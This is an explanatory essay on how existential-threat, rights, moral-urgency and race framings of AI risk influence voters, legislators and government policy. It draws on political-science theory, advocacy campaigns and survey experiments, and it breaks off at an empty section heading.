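# How framings of AI risk as moral urgency, existential threat or rights affect government policy

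## What are the three ways of framing AI risk, and who uses them?

The framing of AI risk is how campaigners, researchers, companies and officials present the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) when they want governments to act on those dangers or to leave the technology alone. People use three framings to argue for restraint. The first is that AI threatens human survival or human control over the future. The second is that it endangers rights the law already recognises, such as privacy, equality and due process. The third is that it is a wrong that decent people must stop now, as when armies let machines choose whom to kill or companies sell artificial companions to children. A fourth, competing framing is that AI is a contest for growth and national power, which a country may lose by regulating too much.

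The disagreement is partly about how bad AI is, but each framing also implies different views of what a government should do. A minister who accepts one framing will see some laws as obviously needed and others as irrelevant.

### What a frame is

Scholars of politics and the media call such a presentation a frame. In *Framing*, the American communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them stand out, so that the audience comes away with a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it identified civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four elements.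 Omissions also shape the audience's view, since a reader who sees only one account of a war has nothing to compare it with.

Framing doesn't require lying. Two opposed frames may each consist of true statements, in which case fact-checking can't refute either one. A frame is a way of presenting information, not the information itself. For example, the fact that an AI model ranks job applicants belongs to no frame until someone presents it as discrimination or as productivity.

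A frame differs more subtly from an argument. An argument runs from premises to a conclusion, and an opponent can attack the premises or the reasoning. A frame determines which conclusions people argue about in the first place. On Entman's account, American politicians and journalists debated two remedies before the 1991 war with Iraq, going to war immediately or imposing sanctions and probably going to war later. They hardly discussed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because leading politicians had tacitly agreed not to propose it. A frame can also change opinion without changing anyone's beliefs. Entman cites survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Respondents learned nothing new about the disease, but the wording changed which considerations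 came to mind first.

The effect of a frame is harder to separate from the effect of new information when the subject is AI. According to the overview *Framing Theory*, researchers distinguish equivalency frames, which put the same content in different words (such as lives saved or deaths), from emphasis frames, which bring forward different considerations. AI risk frames are emphasis frames, and some contain claims that are new to the audience. A voter who first hears from a campaigner that AI could end human life, and then wants a ban, may have responded to the claim itself rather than its framing. So "the extinction frame works" can mean either that the claim persuaded people or that the framing did.

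### One model, four descriptions

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose AI model. The model writes software, works for days without supervision, and helps the company design its successor. An employer uses it to rank job applicants, and a police force uses it to search camera footage. Teenagers confide in it at night. An army is testing whether it can select targets. The company is American, and a Chinese competitor is some months behind. Even if they agree on all these facts, people who use the four frames will describe the situation in four different ways.

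| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | A successor may escape human control | Companies building what they cannot control | They gamble with everyone's life | A halt, or a licence before development |
| Rights | Applicants and suspects suffer errors they cannot contest | Employers, police and vendors who skip the checks | The treatment is unequal and unaccountable | Legal duties, and redress through courts or regulators |
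| Moral urgency | Children bond with a product; a machine selects people to kill | Makers and buyers who put profit or convenience first | No decent society permits this | Prohibition of the use |
| Race | A rival country may overtake | Slow permits, heavy rules, too little investment | Leaders have a duty to win | Subsidy and lighter regulation |

The existential-threat frame focuses on future AI systems and pays little attention to the employer and the teenagers. On this view, governments have to act before a dangerous system exists, because nobody can sue after an extinction. They could either halt the work or require companies to get a licence first, and people who use this frame disagree about which is right. When the heads of several AI companies called in September 2026 for "pacing" the technology, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI objected that slowing down would do nothing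 about the threat. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that governments had to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, by which Miotti meant swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control.

The rights frame depends on an identifiable victim. If an AI model marks down an applicant because of her age, she can complain, a regulator can demand the records, and a court can order compensation, while the model stays on sale. The frame is quick to use because lawyers can often rely on existing statutes, but this also ties it to harms that the law can recognise. There is no obvious claimant against a system that nobody has built yet, though some lawyers dispute this, as discussed below.

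The moral urgency framing focuses on uses of AI that people consider wrong, such as autonomous military targeting and artificial companions for children. Someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill a person will not be satisfied by a test showing that the machine does it accurately. People who use this framing therefore demand bans, usually on these uses rather than on the models themselves. To them, weighing harms against benefits, as regulators ordinarily do, seems to miss the point.

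People who use the race frame see Chinese competition as the problem and most other facts about AI as good news. They worry about falling behind a rival, so they see any rule that slows domestic developers as help to foreign ones. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) divides this frame in two. Advocates of the "innovation" frame ask for research funding, a larger trained workforce and coordination between industry, universities and government. Advocates of the "competition" frame warn of the economic and security threat of losing to China. This section uses one name for both because they often appear together and lead to similar requests.

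People match each framing of AI risk to a policy more by habit than by logic. Someone who fears extinction may ask for public money for safety research, and a general who wants to win the AI race may conclude that winning wars requires reliable models. Still, each framing makes one request seem obvious, and each request goes to a different institution. Existential fears lead to a licensing agency or treaty body, rights claims to a court, moral appeals to a legislature drafting a ban, and the race to a ministry of industry.

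### Who uses each frame, and who pays

Groups campaigning for a ban on superintelligence now use the existential-threat frame most insistently. One of them, ControlAI, reports on its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign. Some people inside the industry use the frame too. Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that in 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, and that congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a ban on it.

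The best-documented money on this side belongs to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, whose executive director has endorsed ControlAI's campaign. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. According to its *Finances* page, the institute accepts nothing from governments, big technology companies or firms trying to build artificial general intelligence, and its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who has no role in its decisions. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show a narrow funding base. One donor accounted for 99% of revenue, and $45.2 million of the $45.4 million total came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director.

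Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States and the European Digital Rights network in Brussels use the rights frame most consistently, along with the civil-liberties lawyers and data-protection officials who work with them. Members' donations and grants from charitable foundations pay for most of the groups' work.

Churches and interfaith bodies, parents' and child-safety organisations, and the campaign against autonomous weapons frame AI risk as morally urgent. Faith bodies rely mainly on their members' donations, while the smaller child-safety groups rely on private donors and foundations. Many of these organisations are older than the AI debate and already had a following when they joined it, whereas the superintelligence campaigns had to build one from scratch.

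Companies, their investors and security officials describe AI as a race. Companies and investors pay for the race out of sales and capital, while security officials use public budgets. Schiff names the Congressional AI Caucus, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy among the American bodies that have backed this competition frame. It was not always the most common frame in Congress. Of 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, Schiff found the innovation frame in 417, an "ethics" frame, which covers bias, transparency, human rights and safety, in 413, and the competition frame in 187. Extinction had no category of its own. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame rose only later, so these counts do not reflect today's Congress.

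### Three narratives and three frames

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the debate differently, comparing three groups through a close reading of one text from each. The first group warns of existential risk, and its text is *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be lethal. The second, "accelerationists", wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and its text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. The third, "critical AI scholars", studies present harms and inequality, and its text is the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. The paper examines what future each text's writers want, whom they expect to win and lose, what role they give science, and whether they think people can still change course.

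The three remedies differ widely. MIRI wants an internationally agreed "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, and Andreessen wants markets left alone. DAIR wants researchers to work with the communities that bear the harm, to pay them for it, and to keep the right not to build a system at all. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev find a kind of determinism in all three framings. Each group treats the future as fixed (doom, abundance or deeper injustice) unless its own remedy prevails. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that this narrows the choices governments think they have.

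MIRI's text fits the existential-threat frame almost exactly, but Andreessen's and DAIR's texts fit the scheme less well. Andreessen's enemies are regulators and pessimists. National rivalry is more prominent in President Trump's January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI, which Oldenburg and Papyshev read as both accelerationist and nationalist. DAIR shares concerns such as surveillance and racial bias with rights campaigners, but a rights lawyer wants a court to apply the law to a company, while DAIR wants to change who decides what engineers build. The scheme has no group for parents, churches and opponents of autonomous weapons, though DAIR's defence of refusal comes closest to them.

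The evidence is thin for a claim about governments, because three manifestos written as pure statements of a position reveal little about how lobbyists talk to committees. Oldenburg and Papyshev also link the critical scholars' narrative to the European Union's AI Act, and the existential one to part of the work of Britain's AI Security Institute. These links are resemblances, and they concede that it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

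### Mixed frames

Few campaigners use only one frame. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life in international human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI against the possibility of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, states can have a legal duty to act before anyone has been harmed, and campaigners who warn of extinction can appeal to human rights law. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has endorsed ControlAI's campaign. Miotti borrows from the race frame, stressing that AI in general is vital for defence and economic competitiveness and that superintelligence threatens every nation's sovereignty.

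A claim about survival is usually a moral claim as well. When MIRI complains that the laboratories are not taking the problem seriously, it is making a moral judgement about a cause, which Entman lists among the functions of a frame. Groups that use different frames also form coalitions. ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and so did the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the democracy group Common Cause. If a law followed from such a coalition, each member could credit its own frame.

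Theories of how ideas influence states suggest where to look for a frame's effect on policy, and experiments can test whether a frame shifts the opinions of voters or legislators, but neither can establish what a government did and why. One clue is whether a government's remedy fits the frame. A government that responds to extinction warnings with a licensing law has plausibly accepted the frame, while one that responds with subsidies is using the language of one frame and the policy of another. Timing is a second clue, and comparison with governments that heard the same warnings and did nothing is a third. Even then, money, scandal or party interest may explain the policy better. The existential frame had reached official language by January 2024, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at Davos of the "existential threat" of runaway AI, but it is much harder to show that any state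 acted differently as a result.

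## How could an idea, apart from money or force, change what a government does?

Many scholars of international politics would say that an idea alone can't change what a government does. On their view, governments choose whatever best serves their security, wealth and re-election, then give speeches to make the choice look good. This view seems right when a UN secretary-general speaks of an existential threat and no state visibly changes course.

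Constructivists, a school of international-relations scholars that formed in the late 1980s, argue that a government's interests depend partly on ideas it shares with others about who it is, who its friends are and how a state of its kind behaves. In a well-known example from 1995, Alexander Wendt, one of the school's founders, noted that five North Korean nuclear weapons alarm the United States more than five hundred British ones. A shared understanding that Britain is an ally can explain this difference, while the weapons themselves can't. A sceptic may answer that this understanding only reflects a long history of compatible interests, and scholars still dispute whether the understanding or the interests came first.

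### Consequences and appropriateness

March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two ways people make decisions. Under the "logic of consequences", they predict the results of each option and pick the one that best serves their preferences. Under the "logic of appropriateness", they ask what kind of situation they are in, what role they hold, and what the rules of that role require.

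Suppose a police force asks a minister for live facial recognition. A minister who reasons from consequences weighs arrests against errors, cost and votes. One who reasons from appropriateness asks whether scanning a crowd amounts to searching people without grounds, which ministers in a state under the rule of law don't order. Both may refuse, but a campaigner has to approach them differently. The first will respond to a boycott or a lost by-election, while the second may respond to a new description of what the cameras do. In the second case, a frame could have an effect of its own.

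March and Olsen list four accounts of how the two logics, calculation and rule-following, combine. The clearer logic may prevail over the vaguer one. One logic may settle the large decision and the other the details. People may start by calculating and come to follow rules as they gain experience. Or one logic may be a special case of the other, so that rules are a way to save the effort of calculating, or calculation is itself the rule for certain roles.

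If officials act on whichever is clearer, the expected consequences or the rules of their role, then rules should count for more with superintelligence, because nobody can calculate its consequences with much confidence. But ministers have no settled role in relation to human extinction, whereas an equality regulator knows what to do with a discrimination complaint. On this account, the rights frame starts with an advantage over the existential-threat frame, however large the danger is.

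### The life cycle of a norm

Most of the shared ideas that interest constructivists are norms, meaning standards of proper behaviour for a certain kind of actor. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) traces how a norm spreads from a few believers to nearly everyone.

A new norm begins with norm entrepreneurs, people who try to persuade others to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they need a frame because they always compete with existing norms. The suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike partly because the views they opposed about a woman's proper place were also the accepted standard of good manners.

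If the entrepreneurs win over enough governments, others begin to adopt the idea more quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink put the threshold at about a third of all states. Between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, twenty countries gave women the vote, roughly a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed a treaty by the end of that year.

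Finnemore and Sikkink call this rush a cascade and attribute it to pressure among states. Governments that have adopted the norm praise those that follow and censure those that don't, sometimes with sanctions. Leaders then adopt the norm because they want to gain legitimacy, to belong, or to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, states follow the norm out of habit and nobody debates it. Professional training helps because ministries hire lawyers, doctors and economists who have already learned certain norms.

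Researchers can detect a norm before anyone obeys it, because people who break a norm tend to explain themselves. In the 1990s American officials kept explaining why they needed land mines in South Korea, although American conduct there had not changed. Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanations as evidence of a norm, since without one the officials would have had nothing to explain.

The article also describes a case in which wording seems to have mattered by itself. Opponents of cutting girls' genitals made little headway while they called it "female circumcision", because many people approve of male circumcision. They gained supporters once they called the same practice mutilation and campaigned against "violence against women". But the women's movement was also growing in those years, and without a comparison campaign that kept the old wording, it is hard to tell how much the change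 in wording contributed.

The life cycle describes how norms spread better than it predicts whether they will. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or can predict where it will. Some norms never tip. For example, many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also campaigned against alcohol, but the campaign against alcohol failed.

Counting the states that adopt a norm would be misleading for AI. A third of the UN's members, about sixty-five states, could sign a ban on superintelligence without slowing anyone down if none of them had a frontier company. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and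 Europe do most AI development, so the critical states are few and powerful. The land-mine treaty could do good without the United States because every country that gave up mines spared some lives, but a ban on superintelligence would lose most of its value if one capable state stayed out.

*The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakpahan and Ermansyah, 2025) applies the norm life cycle to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, six principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life released in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The Rome Call also differs from the classic cases, in which norm entrepreneurs start outside and have to persuade the powerful, because two powerful companies helped make the norm that would bind them. Pakpahan and Ermansyah think it unrealistic to expect companies to follow such principles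 without strict regulation.

### Networks, and how to judge them

Entrepreneurs often find that their own government won't listen. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) explains how they then join a transnational advocacy network, a set of campaigners in several countries who share values and trade information. Local activists send evidence to groups abroad, those groups press foreign governments or international bodies, and the foreign governments press the one at home. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes the route as local, then international, then local again.

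Argentina under the military junta of 1976 is their fullest example. Relatives of people whom the junta had abducted could get nothing from Argentine courts. Exiles and groups such as Amnesty International took the evidence abroad, and Washington cut military aid. In 1978 the junta agreed to admit inspectors from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, in return for the release of American export finance. Disappearances declined in these years. (The junta had also killed most of the guerrillas and activists it was looking for, so the campaign cannot claim the whole decline.)

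Campaigns against superintelligence resemble what *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) calls an inverse boomerang, in which an international organisation, blocked at the international level, starts a campaign and takes it to particular countries. ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers in four countries fit that description. These campaigns don't start with a local victim who asks for help. That matters for legitimacy, because a campaign that began with a local request can at least point to the people it speaks for.

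Keck and Sikkink distinguish four kinds of politics that networks practise. Information politics means getting credible facts quickly to the people who can use them, usually by joining statistics to testimony, such as an audit of a hiring model's error rates and the story of one rejected applicant. Symbolic politics uses an event or image to make sense of a distant problem, as a famous scientist's resignation from an AI company might. Leverage politics brings in someone stronger, and the leverage may be material, like the American aid money, or moral, when publicity shames the target. Accountability politics holds the powerful to what they have publicly said. For example, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords of 1975 largely to secure recognition of Europe's post-war borders, but the text also included human rights commitments. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had formed a group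 to report on whether the government was keeping them.

Keck and Sikkink judge a campaign's success by five stages of influence. A campaign may put an issue on the agenda, change the language of governments and international bodies, change procedures (for example by winning hearings or a new office), change policy, and change conduct. The campaign against the marketing of infant formula in poor countries shows that years can separate these stages. The British charity War on Want put the issue on the agenda in 1974 with a pamphlet called *The Baby Killer*, and activists began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977. In 1981 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a marketing code by 118 votes to one, with only the United States voting against. Nestlé promised in 1984 to follow the code, and the boycott ended. Campaigners resumed it in 1988, saying the company was still breaking the code,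 so its conduct was still in dispute 14 years after the pamphlet.

Most of what governments had produced on AI by the early 2020s belongs to the stages of language and procedure. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 154 regulatory initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. Many of the international ones, such as the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, are not binding. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same three claims across such texts: AI opens a new epoch, AI is inevitable, and AI brings both opportunities and risks. States keep control of the agenda, the negotiations and how agreements are carried out. A text that pairs opportunity with risk can satisfy people who use any of the frames, but none of them can use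 it to hold its signatories to much.

Counting harms is no better a measure. A campaign that exposes an abuse can make advocacy look ineffective, because people now hear about the abuse all the time. Sikkink later called this an "information paradox" in a chapter for a 2018 volume from Dejusticia, a Colombian human-rights centre. A rising number of reported AI incidents might likewise mean more harm or just better reporting.

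### Emergencies, experts and open windows

Governments sometimes move much faster than a norm spreads. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde study how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, a process they call securitisation. A speaker, usually an official or someone else with standing, declares that something valuable faces destruction. This attempt succeeds if the relevant audience, such as a parliament or the voters, accepts the claim, so that politicians can defend measures that ordinary politics would block, such as secrecy, emergency powers and spending without the usual scrutiny. It can succeed even if they never take those measures. Persuasive attempts tend to describe a threat to existence, a point of no return and a way out.

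The extinction warning follows this plot. But Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also observe that audiences accept such claims about states and nations more readily than about humankind, partly because rivalry with other nations strengthens national identity. Framing AI as a race involves both a nation and a rival. So an official could convince an audience that AI is a matter of survival, and the exceptional measure that follows could be emergency support for domestic AI companies, the opposite of what the campaigners wanted.

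Experts can change policy with much less publicity. Peter Haas, in a 1992 article in *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of valid knowledge and a policy project. Ministers facing a technical problem often don't know what their interests are, so they ask experts, who define the problem for them. Ministries then hire some of the experts, and the advice becomes routine. According to Finnemore and Sikkink's account of Haas's study of Mediterranean pollution, ecologists persuaded governments to create new clean-up agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

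AI researchers fit the definition badly on the question of extinction. They disagree about whether superintelligence would kill people and about what would count as evidence, and many of the best informed work for AI companies. Haas's theory implies that policy influence would be more likely for narrower groups with shared tests, such as specialists who measure bias in hiring software or who check whether a model can break into computer networks.

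John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that an idea's influence also depends on timing. Kingdon interviewed American officials, lobbyists and researchers about health and transport policy over four years, and described problems, policies and politics as three largely separate streams. Problems get attention through disasters, statistics and complaints. Specialists develop policies and keep proposals ready for years. Politics shifts with elections and changes in the public mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly. People with a proposal wait for that moment and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention. In Kingdon's example, American advocates of public transport presented it first as a cure for traffic, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage of the 1970s.

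This weakens the case that frames shape policy, since the buses stayed the same while the reasons for them changed. A frame can still connect a waiting proposal to a problem that has just become urgent. An advocate with a frame but no draft law will probably miss the opportunity.

### Winning without persuading

The theories so far mostly assume that a frame works by changing minds. In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson argue that persuasion is a poor concept to build on, both theoretically and methodologically, partly because nobody can observe what a politician believes. They propose rhetorical coercion instead, in which a claimant makes a public demand in terms that the opponent can't reject without losing the audience. The opponent may privately believe none of it, but gives way because they have no acceptable reply.

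Their example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men have been liable to conscription since the 1950s. Israeli politicians had long used military service to justify the privileges of full citizenship. Druze leaders answered that Druze men served too, and asked for equal treatment. Politicians could not call service irrelevant without giving up their usual defence of those privileges. Arab citizens who didn't serve could not use the argument, however good their case was on other grounds.

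A public demand has two parts, the frame and the action that supposedly follows from it, and an opponent may contest either. A minister can agree that superintelligence is dangerous but add that a rival state would build it anyway, and most audiences will accept that as a reasonable reply. It is far harder to find an acceptable reply to a parent whose child has died after months of conversation with a chatbot. The model also predicts that when public attention moves elsewhere, officials who were persuaded will keep to the policy, while those who merely lacked an acceptable reply will quickly weaken it.

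### Scoring the three frames

Keck and Sikkink expect networks to succeed when the issue involves either bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short causal chain from the harm to someone responsible, or the denial of legal equality. The network should also be dense, and the target should be open to material pressure or shame. The table shows how the three restraining frames score on the conditions about issues and targets, with Krebs and Jackson's condition in the last row. The scores are judgements, and a campaigner would dispute some of them.

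| Condition | Existential threat | Rights | Moral urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people suffer bodily harm | No: the victims are everyone, at some later date | Sometimes, as in a violent wrongful arrest | Yes: children who harm themselves, people whom a weapon kills |
| Short causal chain | No: it runs through systems nobody has built | Partly: employer, vendor and developer can blame each other | Fairly short for children; for weapons, commander and manufacturer can blame each other |
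| Denial of legal equality | No | Yes | No |
| Target open to shame or pressure | Partly: company heads who have voiced the warning themselves | Yes, where regulators and courts have powers | Yes for consumer companies; weakly for armies |
| Opponents lack an acceptable reply | No: "a rival will build it" | Partly: "the rules will cost jobs" | Yes for children; for armies, "our machines kill fewer civilians" |

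If Keck and Sikkink are right about the conditions, laws to protect children should advance furthest and fastest through the five stages. Rights claims should do well in places that already have strong equality and data-protection law, and progress as fast as regulators and courts act. The campaign against autonomous weapons has the right kind of victim, but because its target is the wrong kind, it should influence official language and win votes long before it persuades the main military powers. The extinction warning should get onto agendas and into speeches but not lead to binding law. A strict licensing law for frontier models, passed without an accident first, would be strong evidence against Keck and Sikkink's theory.

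Some evidence already counts against these claims. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, argues that they are no more terrible than other weapons, so their cruelty can't explain why states singled them out. Price instead points out that people associated them with poison, which had long been prohibited. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is even harder for the theory to explain. Thinning of the ozone layer causes skin cancers, but nobody can identify the particular people who get cancer because of it, and few voters could explain the chemistry. Governments still agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, at a time when they had only a few manufacturers to deal with and expected substitutes to become available.

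The scores can also change. Campaigners made the causal chain from Nestlé to infant deaths seem shorter by focusing on the company's advertising of infant formula rather than on poverty, dirty water and mothers' decisions. Campaigners may yet do the same for extinction from AI, perhaps by focusing on one company's decision to let a model train its successor.

### Telling a frame's effect from something else

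Even a correct prediction wouldn't prove that the frame caused the policy. A law to protect children might pass because it costs large companies little and burdens their smaller competitors. Researchers need to rule out three other explanations each time. The government may have wanted the policy for reasons of security or growth. Firms may have asked for it, or shaped it until they could accept it. A war, scandal or accident can also discredit old ideas and send governments looking for new ones, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe of wars and depressions, and the government might then have acted whatever campaigners called the problem.

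The easiest test of whether a frame caused a decision is timing, since a frame that arrived after the decision can't have caused it. The relevant date is that of the decision, not the draft, because the policy specialists Kingdon describes may have had the draft for a decade. A government may also act before a campaign begins because it expects one.

Wording is stronger evidence if it is distinctive. When a definition or numerical threshold from a campaign's proposal appears in a statute, somebody in the ministry read the proposal. The general phrases that Natorski finds in official texts can't show this, because everyone uses them. Even copied wording proves only that the proposal reached the government, which may have already made up its mind and borrowed a competent draft that was available.

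The most impressive evidence that an idea changed policy is a government acting against its apparent interests. From 1807 Britain spent some sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade. In a 1999 article, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that this cost nearly two per cent of national income a year and that about 5,000 British people died in the effort. Losses on that scale are very hard to explain by strategy or profit. In their account, the idea motivated a well-organised religious minority that cared intensely about slavery, and governments with thin majorities needed its votes. The cabinet therefore acted out of ordinary party interest rather than a change of heart.

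To explain a government's conduct by its interests, an analyst has to say beforehand what those interests are. Otherwise anyone can defend the explanation by adding reputation or self-respect to the list, and no conduct could count against it. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly point out that following a norm can be self-interested, depending on how one defines the interest.

People most often skip comparing a government that acted with governments that heard the same warning and did nothing. If nine did nothing and one passed a law, the researcher should ask what else was different about that one. Governments that adopted the policy without the frame also weaken the case that the frame caused it.

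Conduct may also shape ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* (Huelss and Bode, 2024) examines how AI technologies may shape international norms, and draws attention to practices outside public debate. If armies grow used to letting software pick targets, the accepted standard of human control may fall to match what they already do. In that case, a researcher who found that the conduct matched the standard would be wrong to conclude that the standard came first.

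### When the decision came first

Often the evidence will suggest that a government chose a policy for its own reasons and adopted the frame to defend it. In such cases the frame did not cause the choice, but it can still bring in supporters who would have opposed the same policy under another description, and so decide whether the policy passes. It can also affect what the policy contains, since a minister who has talked publicly about "safety" will find it awkward to publish a bill with no safety provisions.

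A government's public statements also give critics something to quote. Soviet leaders signed the Helsinki Accords to secure recognition of borders and had no intention of freeing anyone, but dissidents could then cite the text against them. Suppose a government restricts sales of advanced chips to a rival to gain an advantage, but says it does so because powerful AI is dangerous. Campaigners can then ask why the danger doesn't justify limits at home, and officials will have to answer or find another reason for the restriction.

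## Do frames change what voters and legislators think and do?

It is hard to show that a frame caused a law, because a government decides once and usually has several reasons. Experiments get around this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages about AI, then asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the answers can be attributed to the messages. But the setting is artificial, since participants are paid to read, see no opposing arguments, and answer a few minutes later.

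In these experiments, messages about AI typically change people's beliefs about it by less than one point on a five- or seven-point scale, and they change support for regulation even less. Legislators are harder to study, and most of the evidence about them is about what they click on or post, not how they vote.

### Reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

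The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms. The only sign of a drop came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third experiment had more participants and found no drop. In the first, the extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for present harm by 0.18 points, perhaps because any alarming story makes the technology seem more powerful. Individual voters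 therefore seem able to hold both worries at once. Whether talk of extinction takes up regulators' time is a separate question, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and a survey of the public can't answer it.

A longer encounter may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if companies develop it unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But the audience chose to come, and the survey had no comparison group. Their estimate was also high before the talk. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%, though the question was worded differently. Attendees who already knew the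 subject well changed their estimates less. If the same is true of the wider public, warnings of extinction will change fewer minds as people get used to them.

### Fear, hope and a remedy

People can believe that AI is dangerous without wanting laws about it, and an Oxford master's dissertation measured the two separately. Its author, Johanna, summarises it in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The experiment divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read one article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

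The fearful article raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to credibility and partly to readers' belief that regulation would work.

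That fits Entman's account, in which a frame can supply a remedy. A reader who learns only that AI may kill everyone has a reason to want it stopped, but no reason to think that an agency could manage it. But the evidence is weak. There was only one article for each emotion, so an emotion could seem more effective only because its article was better written. Johanna also concedes testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

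In May 2024 an experiment with about 3,000 other Americans compared the effects of good and bad news about AI. One group read a mock newspaper article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read a parallel article on how AI would damage them, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the bad news lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points, twice as much as the good news raised them. It also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

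The good news didn't reduce support for regulation. People apparently can become keener on AI without wanting less regulation, which counts against the expectation that the race frame turns the public against rules. However, the article promised better lives, not victory over China, so it tested only the part of the race frame that concerns growth. There are also two reasons for caution about the size of these effects. The bad-news article combined job losses, errors, surveillance and other harms, so nobody can tell which of them changed readers' minds. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so the other groups may have ended up with more attentive people.

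### Jobs and children

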